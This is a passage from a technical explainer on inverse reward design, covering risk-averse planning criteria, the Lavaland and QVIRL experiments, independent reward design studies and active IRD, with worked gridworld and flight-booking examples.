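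Another option is the *training feature counts*, which are the proxy's feature expectations $\tilde\phi$ in the training environment. The agent then falls back on behaviour that resembles what it would have done in training. On Alice's training map, the robot's route crossed four dirt cells and was worth −4 under all four candidates. Subtracting the same −4 everywhere doesn't change how the routes rank, so the robot again takes the detour. This reference is attractive because the agent knows more about the value of its training behaviour than about almost anything else.

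The last reference compares a path with the alternatives to it. For each candidate $w_i$, the agent subtracts

$$c_i = \log \int \exp\left(w_i^\top \phi(\xi)\right) d\xi$$

which turns the return into $\log P(\xi \mid w_i)$, the log probability that a noisy agent pursuing $w_i$ would take the path. Loosely, this corrects for how much reward is available under each candidate. With only our two routes to integrate over, the worst log probability is about −3.0 for the short route and −7.0 for the detour, so this planner crosses the lava.

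That result makes more sense in terms of *regret*, the intended reward the robot loses by not taking the best route. The constant $c_i$ is close to the best return available under $w_i$, so the planner approximately minimises its worst regret. If lava is harmful, crossing it loses 3 points compared with the detour. If lava is harmless, the detour loses 7 points compared with crossing. Crossing therefore has the smaller worst regret, and the robot should go round only if the possible lava penalty exceeds 14 points. The crossing will alarm someone who thinks of lava as fatal, because a penalty of 10 is too small to express that.

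Choosing a zero point for the rewards does not set their scale. Suppose the candidate reward that gives lava no penalty had all its weights multiplied by ten, so that dirt has a reward of −10 and lava still has a reward of 0. It would rank every path as before, but the detour's return would now be −80, and the worst-case planner, using the returns as written, would cross the lava. In practice, the prior determines how large the weights can be, so the planner's caution also depends on the choice of prior.

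### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the whole method in *Lavaland*, a gridworld (a map of square cells) in which the robot moves in the four compass directions. They generated maps in which neighbouring cells tend to match and the share of each terrain stays close to a target. The training maps are 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test maps are 66.5 percent dirt, 28.5 percent grass and 5 percent lava.

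The experiment has four conditions. In the first two, which the paper calls proofs of concept, the robot has indicators that label the terrain. In the other two, the terrain is *latent*, meaning the robot never observes it directly. It has only 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a normal distribution whose mean and variance depend on the terrain.

| Condition | What the robot observes | The proxy | How lava can mislead |
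|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | one indicator each for grass, dirt, target and lava | weights picked uniformly at random | lava never occurs in training, so any weight on it goes untested |
| Reward hacking | two sensors with three indicators each | weights picked uniformly at random | lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per cell | linear regression on sampled observations | the regression gives lava an arbitrary value |
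| Classifier features | 50 numbers per cell | weights on a classifier's labels | the classifier has to call lava grass, dirt or target |

In both latent conditions, the designer intends rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and has forgotten that lava might exist. In the raw-observation condition, the researchers sampled 1,000 examples of the three terrains the designer considered and fitted a linear function that predicts the reward from the 50 numbers. In the classifier condition, they assigned the three values directly to the classifier's outputs.

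The robot has no concept of lava, but it can still be uncertain about lava's value because there are 50 weights and only three familiar terrains. If we ignore the random variation between cells, training can fix at most three combinations of the weights, the ones that give the value of a typical dirt, grass or target cell. The value of a typical lava cell will usually depend on other combinations too. Reward functions that give the same values to everything in training can therefore give very different values to lava, and a worst-case planner will find one that makes lava bad.

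The researchers compared a literal agent with two IRD agents. One IRD agent approximated the normalising constant using sampled proxies, and the other used the constant from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The researchers measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell. They reasoned that a conservative robot should plan to avoid any kind of cell it has never encountered.

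"Inverse Reward Design" presents its results as bar charts without printed values, so this report can describe only the pattern. In both proof-of-concept conditions, the IRD agents entered lava less often than the literal agent. The paper says they reliably avoid these failures when the features are simple terrain indicators. The pattern was essentially the same with raw observations, although the chart for the latent conditions has a scale that goes up to 0.8, compared with 0.4 for the proofs of concept.

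Every method did worse with classifier features. The literal agent did worse because it classifies each cell before valuing it. A test map has several lava cells, and there is a fair chance that the classifier mistakes at least one of them for the target, which then attracts the robot. The IRD agents did worse because they learn from behaviour planned on classified terrain but look for a reward that is linear in the 50 raw numbers, and classification is not linear. They have to find a linear reward that reproduces the behaviour and also work out how uncertain it is. The first task is much easier when the proxy is itself linear in the raw numbers. The drop in performance with classifier features is the least encouraging result in the paper, because Alice puts rewards on the output of a classifier in the original story.

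The measure is also narrow because it counts only whether the robot enters lava, so a robot that never left its starting cell would have a perfect score. The results do not include how often the robot reached the target or how much intended reward it earned. Because the unknown terrain was always harmful, avoiding all of it could not hurt.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the inference from the effect of the caution, because the literal agent lacks both. A third agent, with no posterior, that avoided any cell unlike those in training would help separate them, and it might do about as well on this measure. IRD should beat such an agent when a new kind of cell is harmless and the training environment provides enough evidence of that, but Lavaland has no such case.

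### Which planner worked

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose the worst-case planner for these experiments by testing every combination of the two ways to take the minimum and the three reference points, then keeping the best-performing one. They ran these tests with the feature encodings from the side-effects and reward-hacking conditions. Since those conditions also appear in the main experiment, the proof-of-concept results probably overstate slightly how well the method works.

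The largest difference was that taking the minimum reward at each step was substantially more robust than taking it over the whole path. Inverse Reward Design suggests that this has to do with how well the posterior is approximated, because the planner works from a limited sample of reward functions. To be cautious about every kind of cell, the per-step version can use one sampled function that makes lava bad and others that make other cells bad, while the whole-path version needs a single function that makes all of them bad.

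To illustrate the gap, suppose there are five kinds of unknown cell and the agent draws ten reward functions, with each kind having an independent one-half chance of being harmful under each function. There is a 99.5 percent chance that every kind is harmful under at least one of the ten functions, but only a 27 percent chance that at least one function makes all five kinds harmful.

The per-step rule therefore succeeds partly because the sample is weak. It combines hazards that no single reward function combines. Here that compensates for reward functions the sampler has missed, although it made the rule look like the cruder of the two methods. The argument for the rule would be much weaker with an accurate posterior.

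Among the reference points, the training feature counts did best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps. The test maps had so little lava that the robot could usually find a path much like those in training. They expect the right choice to vary with the situation. A robot in a completely unfamiliar place may have no path that resembles its training. If it can safely stop, the initial state would seem a better fallback. Neither reference suits a car on a motorway, which can't safely stop.

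### What caution costs

An agent that plans for the worst case avoids anything unfamiliar, whether or not it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold just as it would avoid lava.

Suppose the strange terrain is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10. The short route then returns either 9 or −11, and the detour still returns −8. The worst-case planner compares −11 with −8 and takes the detour, which saves 3 points if the terrain is harmful but gives up 17 if it is valuable. The planner would make the same choice even if the terrain were 99 percent likely to be valuable, as long as one sampled reward function assigned it −10.

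How much this matters depends on the task. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, contrast a self-driving car that detects an unfamiliar object on the road with a vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. The car should treat the object as a hazard. The vacuum cleaner has much less to fear, and it would be useless if it refused to clean a red patch of floor because the patch could be lava. Brown et al. cite IRD's lava avoidance as an example of treating the world as completely adversarial.

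Excessive caution can also be dangerous. In another of the paper's examples, a car that considers only improbable disasters may decide never to merge onto a busy highway. In Lavaland, the agent can usually take a path free of lava, and doing so does no harm. But when every option carries some unknown, an agent that plans for the worst case must still accept one of them.

### Softer criteria

An agent can lean towards caution without giving the worst candidate a veto. Brown and colleagues use *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which comes from finance. The agent sorts a plan's returns under all the reward functions in the posterior from worst to best, and averages a fixed share at the bad end, such as the worst tenth. For a return $X$ and a confidence level $\alpha$, this is

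$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \max_{\sigma}\left(\sigma - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ \sigma - X)\big]\right)$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$, it covers the worst tenth. The best $\sigma$ is in effect the cut-off where that tenth begins, and the second term subtracts the average shortfall below it. The formula works when the posterior is a finite set of samples, and it makes the planning problem a linear programme, which standard software solves efficiently. A related measure, *value at risk*, uses only the cut-off and ignores how bad the outcomes beyond it are, so a 1 percent chance of catastrophe would not register at the worst-tenth level. Optimising a plan for value at risk is also NP-hard, meaning no efficient general method is known.

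In one demonstration in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) use a planner that subtracts two standard deviations from the mean reward, whereas other planners subtract a multiple of the variance.

We can compare these rules on Alice's two routes by asking how likely it must be that lava carries a 10-point penalty, rather than none, before the robot takes the detour.

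| Criterion | Robot takes the detour if the probability of harm exceeds |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.70 |
| Mean minus two standard deviations | 0.10 |
| CVaR, worst tenth | 0.07 |
| Mean minus variance | 0.07 |
| Worst case | 0, if a harmful candidate is in the sample |

In this example, the softer criteria are much closer to the worst case than to the mean. But a single stray sample can no longer determine the result by itself, and the designer can adjust the criteria.

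Penalising spread is also flawed, because it treats good surprises like bad ones. Suppose the strange terrain is equally likely to be worth 0 or +10. The short route then returns −1 or 9, and either is better than the detour's −8. The short route's mean is 4 and its variance is 25, so a planner that subtracts the variance scores it at −21 and takes the detour. Subtracting two standard deviations gives −6, so the planner takes the short route. But if the terrain could be worth +20 instead of +10, the score drops to −11 and the planner takes the detour again. CVaR cannot make this mistake, because if a path is better under every reward function, the average of its worst tenth of outcomes is better too.

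### Testing the balance between risk and return

Brown and colleagues combine CVaR with the mean in a method they call BROIL. Its planner maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\psi] + (1-\lambda)\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi]$$

where $\psi$ is the plan's performance under an uncertain reward and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. At 1 the planner considers only the average, and at 0 only the bad tail. With the original even odds on a 10-point lava penalty, Alice's robot would cross the lava if $\lambda$ were above 0.6. Brown and colleagues developed the method for learning from demonstrations, but they note that it accepts any distribution over rewards, including a posterior from IRD. They list the combination with IRD as future work.

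In their first experiment, a factory decides at each of four stages of a machine's life whether to replace parts. Not replacing them usually costs little, but the chance that it costs a great deal grows as the machine ages. They drew 2,000 reward functions from the prior and set $\alpha$ to 0.99, so that CVaR averaged the worst 1 percent. At $\lambda = 1$, the planner never replaced parts. At $\lambda = 0$, it always replaced them in the last stage and sometimes, at random, in the two stages before it. Intermediate values of $\lambda$ gave a slightly lower average return but a much better CVaR.

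The random replacements are not a fault, because randomizing can improve the worst-case expected return. Suppose one route crosses lava, another crosses ice, and the agent has two possible reward functions, one that subtracts 10 points for lava and one that subtracts 10 points for ice. Either route has a worst case of −10, but choosing between them with a coin toss gives an expected return of −5 under both functions. Plans that guard against the worst reward function often hedge like this, although randomizing does not protect a robot that ends up on the harmful terrain.

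The second experiment unintentionally reproduces the reference-point problem. The map has white and red cells, both with unknown costs, and the agent sees one demonstration, which stays on the white cells. Brown and colleagues tried defining $\psi$ as the plan's return and as baseline regret, which is the plan's return minus the demonstrator's return under the same reward function. Subtracting the demonstrator's return is nearly the same as IRD's use of training feature counts, except that the features come from the demonstrator instead of the proxy.

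At $\lambda = 0$ the two definitions led to different behavior. When the return was measured relative to the demonstrator's, red cells looked risky because the demonstrator had never entered one, and the planner avoided them completely. When the return was measured on its own, a long walk over white cells was risky too, because white cells might turn out to have a low reward, and the planner took a shortcut through a red cell. Both planners were as cautious as the method allows, so telling an agent to be careful isn't enough unless someone also specifies what it should regard as normal.

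*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) explains that an agent measured against a demonstrator can copy them where it is uncertain about the reward and improve on them where it is confident that a state is good or bad. The paper also shows that the same framework can use the *entropic risk measure*, another soft criterion, which is more practical than CVaR in that it is differentiable everywhere.

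On the second map, BROIL had better average and tail returns than either a method that plans for the worst case or one that ignores risk. The worst-case method stayed off the red cells but also tried to match the demonstrator's features exactly, which made it wander instead of finishing. Brown and colleagues scored all the methods under the agent's own posterior, without fixing a true reward, so the comparison shows that BROIL balances the risks represented in that posterior. They state that BROIL does not guarantee safety.

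### Does caution pay under the true reward?

The 2026 paper by Bajgar and colleagues also uses learning from demonstrations and includes a test against known rewards. It introduces QVIRL, which computes a posterior over rewards in larger problems than earlier methods could handle.

Their small example resembles Alice's dilemma. An agent knows the reward of every cell on a map except one, which lies on the shortest way to the goal. Its prior for that cell's reward has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10, and the one demonstration it observes is consistent with either going through the cell or going round it. When the agent plans with the posterior mean, it values going through at 8.0 and going round at 5.2, so it goes through. When it subtracts two standard deviations, the value of going through falls to 2.7, so it goes round.

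In a larger test, Bajgar and colleagues generated 100 maps of eight by eight cells with random rewards. For each map, the agent received five demonstrations of five steps, which covered at most 25 of the 64 cells. It then planned either for the mean of its posterior or for the worst tenth. They ran the test with three inference methods: QVIRL, an older approximation called AVRIL, and ValueWalk, a slow sampling method that they used as the standard of accuracy. On their scale, a random policy scores 0 under the true reward and the optimal policy scores 100. Averages under the posterior can exceed 100.

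| Inference | Planned for | True reward | Posterior average | Worst tenth of posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk | worst tenth | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL | mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL | worst tenth | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL | mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL | worst tenth | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| none (optimal policy) | true reward | 100.0 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

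The last two columns use ValueWalk's posterior for every row. Planning for the worst tenth raised the tail by 2.2 points with ValueWalk and 0.7 with QVIRL, but both gains are smaller than the standard errors of the figures being compared. With QVIRL, it also lowered the posterior average by nearly 17 points. Caution therefore helped very little on these maps when the posterior was good.

With AVRIL, planning for the tail raised the true return from well below that of a random policy to 36.7. AVRIL's posterior is badly overconfident. Its 90 percent intervals contained the true reward in only 52 percent of cells. Bajgar and colleagues write that planning for the tail lowers the average return for all methods, but in their own figures it raised AVRIL's. As with the per-step minimum in Lavaland, caution helped most when the inference was poor.

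The row for the optimal policy also shows over-caution. Judged by the worst tenth of the posterior, this policy scores −4.1, far below every cautious plan in the table, because it crosses cells that the demonstrations never covered. Those cells are in fact fine, but an agent with this posterior would have good reason to reject the policy.

These maps have no equivalent of lava, though. Their rewards come from a normal distribution, so a cell a hundred times worse than the others practically never occurs. This makes the maps a fair test of how much reward the agent loses by being cautious in ordinary conditions, but a weak test of how well caution prevents disasters.

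### A second implementation

Independent tests of IRD with cautious planning appear to be scarce. The closest is *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023), which combines a risk-averse planner with repeated questions to the designer. It doesn't rerun the Lavaland experiment, and it isn't fully independent because, according to the forum post *risk averse batch active inverse reward design*, the project modified part of the code from *Active Inverse Reward Design*.

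Liampas compared four planners in a 12-by-12 gridworld. Two assumed the worst reward for each state among 10 or 100 sampled reward functions. The other two subtracted the variance, multiplied by 1 or 100, from the mean reward. The planner with a multiplier of 1 gave the best results, both in reward lost under the true reward function and in the variance of the plan's return. In the example that Liampas illustrates, the planners with 100 samples and with a multiplier of 100 kept the robot close to its starting cell. Liampas calls this tendency *blindness to success*, meaning that the agent values certainty so highly that it ignores its goal. With a large enough multiplier, the agent could even prefer an action that is certainly harmful to a good one whose reward is uncertain.

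While the agent was still unsure of the reward, even the best of the four earned much less true reward than a planner that maximised expected reward. The cautious plans did have consistently lower variance, and in an experiment that introduced new features over time it was almost half as large. The gap in reward shrank abruptly once the designer's simulated answers had almost settled what the reward was, and by then the planner that maximised expected reward was also choosing optimal routes.

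## Can a designer write a separate reward for each environment?

An agent needs less caution if it has better evidence about the intended reward. Designers could supply more evidence, because they usually choose several environments that cover the conditions the agent will meet, then look for one set of reward weights that works in all of them.

*An Auto-tuning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Xia and colleagues, 2018) describes this work for Apollo, Baidu's self-driving platform. Engineers traditionally tune the reward on simple scenarios first, then tune it again when it does badly in a new one. Judging one set of reward weights can take thousands of driving scenarios. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026) reports that engineers still typically tune such weights by trial and error before deployment and leave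 them fixed afterwards.

Changing the reward to repair one environment can break another. Suppose Alice has two training maps. On the first, the robot can cross four dirt cells or two grass cells, and she wants it to take the dirt. On the second, it can cross three grass cells or two sand cells, and she wants it to take the grass. Weights of −1 for dirt, −3 for grass and −4 for sand work on the first map, but on the second the sand route scores −8 and the grass route −9. She cuts the grass penalty to 1.5, which repairs the second map but makes the robot take the grass on the first. Raising the sand penalty to 5 instead would have worked on both. Alice would soon find that fix with three weights and two maps, but with more of each she could spend a long time repairing some maps and breaking others.

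Ratner and colleagues let the designer write a separate proxy reward for each environment, and the robot infers one intended reward from all of them. They call this *independent reward design*, and they call the usual practice of writing one reward for all environments *joint reward design*.

### Combining the proxies

Averaging the proxies doesn't work. Suppose Alice writes (−1, −3, 0) for dirt, grass and sand on the first map, which has no sand, and (0, −1, −2) on the second, which has no dirt. Each proxy produces the route she wants on its own map, but their average, (−0.5, −2, −1), sends the robot over the sand on the second map. Averaging counts the zero she left for sand on the first map as if she had meant it.

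Ratner and colleagues instead apply IRD's observation model to each proxy in the environment Alice wrote it for, and multiply the results. For proxies $\tilde w_1, \dots, \tilde w_N$ and environments $\tilde M_1, \dots, \tilde M_N$, the posterior is

$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w_{1:N}, \tilde M_{1:N}) \propto P(w) \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde w_i \mid w, \tilde M_i) = P(w) \prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi_i\right)}{\tilde Z_i(w)}$$

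Here $\tilde\phi_i$ holds the feature totals that the $i$-th proxy produces in its own environment. The table applies the formula to Alice's two proxies, with $\beta = 1$, equal priors for four candidate rewards, and one possible proxy for each route.

| Candidate weights (dirt, grass, sand) | Likelihood, first map | Likelihood, second map | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −3, −5) | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
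| (−1, −3, 0) | 0.88 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | below 0.001 |
| (−1, −1, −5) | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| (−1, −1, 0) | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.01 |

The first proxy gives no information about sand, and the second gives little about how grass compares with dirt. Only one candidate explains both choices well, so the posterior favours it when both proxies are used. On a new map, where the robot must cross either three dirt cells or one sand cell, the average sand weight in the posterior is about −5, so the robot crosses the dirt. With only the first proxy, the average would be −2.5 and the robot would cross the sand.

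Neither training map offered a choice between dirt and sand, but both can be compared with grass. If Alice made no mistakes, her first proxy implies that a grass cell is worse than two dirt cells, and her second implies that a sand cell is worse than one and a half grass cells. A sand cell must therefore be worse than three dirt cells.

Multiplying the likelihoods is correct only if the proxies are *conditionally independent*, meaning that seeing one proxy would not help someone who already knew the intended reward to predict another. This is a reasonable assumption if Alice starts afresh on each map, but it fails if she copies her last proxy and changes it only when the robot misbehaves, or if she carries the same misunderstanding from map to map. For example, if she wrote separate proxies for two identical copies of the first map, the agent's probability that she minds grass more than dirt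 would rise from 0.88 to 0.98. If the second proxy was just a copy of the first, the probability should stay at 0.88. He and Dragan also assume independence in a version where the designer revises a single proxy to cover a growing set of environments. The assumption is less plausible there, since each revision probably starts from the last.

Each environment has its own normalising constant $\tilde Z_i(w)$, so the agent compares Alice's chosen behaviour only with other behaviour that was possible in the same environment. Fan and colleagues found a similar separation useful when learning rewards from human driving. Their method compares a human driver's path only with random paths from the same starting situation. They illustrate how pooling two scenarios can produce weights that are best for neither, because conditions such as motorways and heavy traffic differ greatly.

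Ratner and colleagues estimate each constant by Monte Carlo integration, averaging over randomly sampled proxies as described earlier. The agent must plan with the sampled proxies in every environment, so five environments need five times as much planning as one. They then use the Metropolis algorithm to draw samples from the posterior. Because the posterior is a product, the algorithm will seldom move to a candidate that explains one proxy very badly, however well it explains the others.

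Finally, the robot plans with the mean of the sampled rewards. Ratner and colleagues want to make rewards easier to write, and they leave risk-averse planning as an option. Lazzati and Metelli also favour averaging when several rewards fit the same behaviour (*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, 2025). They consider it a reasonable compromise between picking an arbitrary reward that fits, which often generalises badly, and planning for the worst one, which can be too conservative.

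### Why separate proxies are easier to find

Ratner and colleagues measure the difficulty of an environment by its *feasible reward set*, which contains every reward that leads the robot to the desired path $\xi$ within some tolerance $\epsilon$:

$$\mathcal{F}_\epsilon(M, \xi) = \{\, w : d(\xi, \xi^*_w) \le \epsilon \,\}$$

In this formula, $\xi^*_w$ is the best path under the weights $w$, and $d$ measures the distance between two paths. In a gridworld the tolerance is zero, so the paths must match exactly. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the equivalent set for an observed optimal policy as the rewards that satisfy certain linear constraints. For Alice's first map, the constraint is that the grass penalty is more than twice the dirt penalty.

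Suppose Alice sets three sliders at random between 0 and 1, one for each penalty. A quarter of all settings give the right route on the first map, and a third give the right route on the second. Only one in 27 works on both, rather than the one in 12 expected if the maps' demands were unrelated, because the first map calls for a high grass penalty and the second for a low one. If she wrote separate proxies, random tuning would take her four attempts on average for the first map and three for the second, or seven in all. A joint proxy would take 27 on average. People don't tune at random, but to write a joint proxy they still have to find a setting in this small overlap, a search that independent design leaves to the inference.

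The calculation also shows a problem with uniform priors. Lazzati and Metelli point out that a prior can be uniform over a cube of rewards and still favour some behaviour over others. If the robot started with a uniform prior over Alice's three sliders, then before she had written anything it would give three-to-one odds that she wanted it to drive over the grass on the first map.

### Do people write better rewards this way?

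Ratner and colleagues first tested independent design with 30 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They used sliders to set the reward weights for a robot in a gridworld. Everyone used both methods on the same five training maps, seeing the maps one at a time for independent design and all together for joint design. No single map contained all the terrains. On each map, participants saw the path produced by a hidden reward and tried to make the robot follow it. Ratner and colleagues then measured regret under the hidden reward on 100 new, randomly generated maps.

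In the second study, 60 participants set four weights for a simulated seven-joint robot arm reaching around a person, a vase and a table. The weights governed the distances from the robot's hand to the person's head, the person's torso, the vase and the table.

Across both studies, independent design took 51.4 percent less time on average and led to 69.8 percent less regret in new environments. Ratings for ease of use were 84.6 percent higher on average. In the gridworld, the mean rating more than doubled, from 2.35 to 5.49, so the increase with the arm must have been much smaller. Among the main results, the time saved in the gridworld had the weakest statistical support, with a p-value of 0.04.

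These figures don't show whether dividing the work caused the improvement. In the joint condition, the robot took the participant's proxy literally, while in the independent condition it treated the proxies as evidence and planned with the mean of a posterior. The improvement could have come entirely from this inference.

Ratner and colleagues therefore gave the joint proxy the same treatment. They assumed that the designer had chosen the single proxy $\tilde w$ for every environment, which gives it the likelihood

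$$P(\tilde w \mid w, \tilde M_{1:N}) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde w \mid w, \tilde M_i)$$

and had the robot plan with the mean of the resulting posterior. Both conditions now used IRD, so the main remaining difference was whether people had written one proxy or five. In the gridworld, IRD reduced the regret from joint design, but independent design still had significantly less. It kept its lead with the arm too. Dividing the work therefore seems to help in its own right.

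The control may still be a little unfair to joint design, because it assumes that a designer writing one reward for five maps is as reliable on each map as a designer working on a single map. He and Dragan ran into a related problem when they simulated designers. Their model adds up the returns from all the environments, so a bad proxy loses more total return as environments are added, and the simulated designer soon wrote proxies close to the intended reward. To keep her making mistakes, they divided $\beta$ by the number of environments. Human designers find tuning harder as environments are added, and a control that allowed for this would treat the joint proxy as weaker evidence. This might close some of the gap, but nobody appears to have tried it.

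### When the advantage shrinks

Ratner and colleagues ran three more gridworld experiments, each with 80 participants, to find out when independent design works best. Independent design took 25.7 percent less time than joint design and led to 43.6 percent less regret across the variations in difficulty and number of maps. A designer could probably expect gains closer to these than to the larger ones from the first two studies.

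One experiment varied how many rewards worked on each map (its feasible set) and how much these sets overlapped. As expected, people working on one map at a time finished faster when its feasible set was larger. Independent design still led to less regret overall, but when the feasible sets were small, the improvement was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Separating the maps doesn't make the designer's job much easier if each map is difficult by itself.

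Yet the more difficult maps led to less regret. To see why, suppose Alice gets a map with three routes: six dirt cells, two grass cells, or one grass cell and two dirt cells. She wants the mixed route, which is best only if the grass penalty is between two and four times the dirt penalty. One in eight random slider settings would work, compared with one in four on her original first map. She will take longer to find a proxy that works, but it will set both an upper and a lower limit on the grass penalty. If the robot later has to choose between five dirt cells and one grass cell, it can conclude that the grass is better. With her original map, it could conclude only that grass was more than twice as bad as dirt, which isn't enough to decide. Regret was highest when the feasible sets and their overlap were both large, and lowest when both were small. However, each of the four combinations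 used only one set of five maps, so other features of those maps may have affected the results.

Another experiment varied how many of the five terrains appeared on each map. Independent design did better than joint design with three or four terrains per map, and about the same with two or five. With two, the designer has only one trade-off to set, which is easy under either method. With all five, the designer has to balance every terrain on every map, so working separately helps little. The benefit for three and four terrains was clearest in the ease-of-use ratings. The differences in time and regret appeared in the researchers' planned direct comparisons but were not significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

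The last experiment used sets of three, five, seven or nine maps. Independent design had less regret and better ratings at every set size, but it was significantly faster only with five maps. With three, a joint reward isn't hard to find. With seven or nine, writing a proxy for each map takes long enough to cancel out the time saved. In the conference abstract, Ratner and colleagues write that independent design "compares favorably" with joint design, which fits the timing results better than "outperforms", the wording in another version of the paper.

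### Copying a path and having a goal

In all these studies, participants copied a path that someone else had chosen. This made it possible to measure regret and kept differences of opinion about the task from affecting the results, but it also removed a large part of reward design. A real designer has to decide what good behaviour would be on each map, and may only discover what she wants by comparing several. Working on one map at a time could make that harder and lead her to write proxies that contradict each other. The hidden reward also used the same features as the sliders, so a correct slider setting was always available to participants.

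In the first gridworld study and the follow-up experiments, everyone did independent design before joint design. Ratner and colleagues note that this may have put independent design at a slight disadvantage, since people had practised on the same maps before the joint task. That is plausible for time and regret, although tiredness could have had the opposite effect. The ratings are harder to interpret, because a joint task may feel especially frustrating just after an easier version of it. In the arm study, the researchers varied the order after noticing strong learning effects in a pilot, and independent design still did better on every measure. The arm study is therefore better evidence, even though its task had only four weights.

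He and Dragan came closer to real design by asking 14 robotics experts to write rewards for the driving behaviour they themselves preferred. But the study compared ways of choosing environments, so its results don't show whether independent design works better than joint design when people have their own goals.

Independent design also assumes that one intended reward exists for all the environments. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single function that works in all of them. The proof concerns rewards that depend only on the current state and action. A similar problem arises in practice when the features leave something out. If Alice wants the robot to keep off grass only in wet parks, she can write a good proxy for a wet park and another for a dry one, but no fixed grass weight will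 work in both unless the robot also has a feature for wetness. Multiplying the likelihoods would still give a posterior, and its mean might be a compromise that suits neither park.

Martinez-Baselga and colleagues avoid the assumption by keeping the weights separate. In their system, a language model reads a description of the driving scenario and any request from the passenger, such as to hurry, and proposes new weights for the planner. The passenger sees a plain-language description of the change and must approve it before it takes effect. The car can therefore use different rewards in different places. But it has no common reward to carry into a new scenario, so it relies on the language model to propose good weights there and on the passenger to notice bad ones.

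If a common reward does exist, the remaining problem is the designer's time. Robotics projects can have far too many training environments for a designer to write a proxy for each. Ratner and colleagues suggest choosing a subset of environments that would lead to good rewards. *CRED* (2026) applies a similar idea to questions about which path a person prefers, searching for environments where the answers should be most informative.

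## What can the agent learn by asking the designer further questions?

An IRD agent learns from a proxy reward which behaviour the designer thinks best in the training environment. It learns much less about how she ranks the other behaviours, which may be the only ones available in a new environment. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues illustrate this in *Active Inverse Reward Design* with an agent that buys plane tickets.

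Alice wants cheap flights, but she would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She first writes a reward with a weight of −1 on price, and the agent picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a weight of −5 on stops, and it picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted. She never thinks about overnight flights, because the agent hasn't wrongly chosen one. The next time it shops, it buys a cheap overnight ticket that she would have paid to avoid.

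IRD alone can't fill in the missing weight. Suppose the training list has three flights. The $6 flight has a stop and flies overnight, the $7 flight is nonstop and also flies overnight, and the $8 flight has a stop but flies by day. If we add Alice's dislikes to the prices, in dollars, the flights cost her 14, 10 and 13. If she didn't mind flying overnight, they would cost her 11, 7 and 13. The $7 flight is best either way. With one possible proxy for each flight, $\beta = 1$ and even prior odds, the agent's probability that she minds overnight flights only moves from 0.50 to 0.49 after it sees her final proxy.

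The agent could learn more by asking Alice to compare the two flights she rejected. She prefers the $8 flight to the $6 flight only if avoiding a night in the air is worth more than $2 to her.

### Small menus of reward functions

In active IRD, the agent asks the designer a series of questions. Each question offers a small menu of reward functions, and she picks the one that produces the best behaviour in the training environment. The agent then updates its posterior with IRD's observation model, except that the menu replaces the full set of proxies she could have written.

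For the two rejected flights, the menu has two rewards, both of which give stops zero weight. One penalises only price and leads to the $6 flight. The other also penalises overnight flights heavily and leads to the $8 flight. Neither reward matches what Alice wants, but she can see which flight is less bad. If she picks the second reward, the probability that she minds overnight flights rises from 0.50 to 0.86 at $\beta = 1$.

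Restricting the designer's choice in this way lets the agent eventually learn more. When a perfectly reliable designer chooses from four rewards at once, the agent learns only which is best, so there are four possible outcomes. If she compares them two at a time, the agent can learn their complete order, which has 24 possibilities. The normalising constant is also much easier to compute, because the agent sums only one term for each reward on the menu.

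### Which question is worth asking?

The agent chooses the menu with the highest *expected information gain*:

$$\text{gain}(\tilde{\mathcal R}_t) = H\left[w \mid \tilde{\mathcal R}_t, \mathcal D_t\right] - \mathbb{E}_{r^* \sim P(r^* \mid \mathcal D_t)}\, H\left[w \mid \tilde{\mathcal R}_t, r^*\right]$$

Here $\tilde{\mathcal R}_t$ is the menu, $w$ is the reward the designer picks from it, $\mathcal D_t$ holds the earlier menus and answers, and $r^*$ is the intended reward. $H$ is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. It is 0 bits when the answer is certain and 1 bit when only two answers are possible and they are equally likely. The first term is the agent's uncertainty about what the designer will answer. The second is the uncertainty about her answer that would remain, on average, if the agent knew the intended reward. This remaining uncertainty comes only from her unreliability.

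The calculation for Alice's flights, with even odds on whether she minds flying overnight and $\beta = 1$, looks like this:

| The two rewards lead to | Uncertainty about the answer | Part due to unreliability | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| the $6 and $7 flights | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 |
| the $7 and $8 flights | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| two identical flights | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| the $6 and $8 flights | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.30 |

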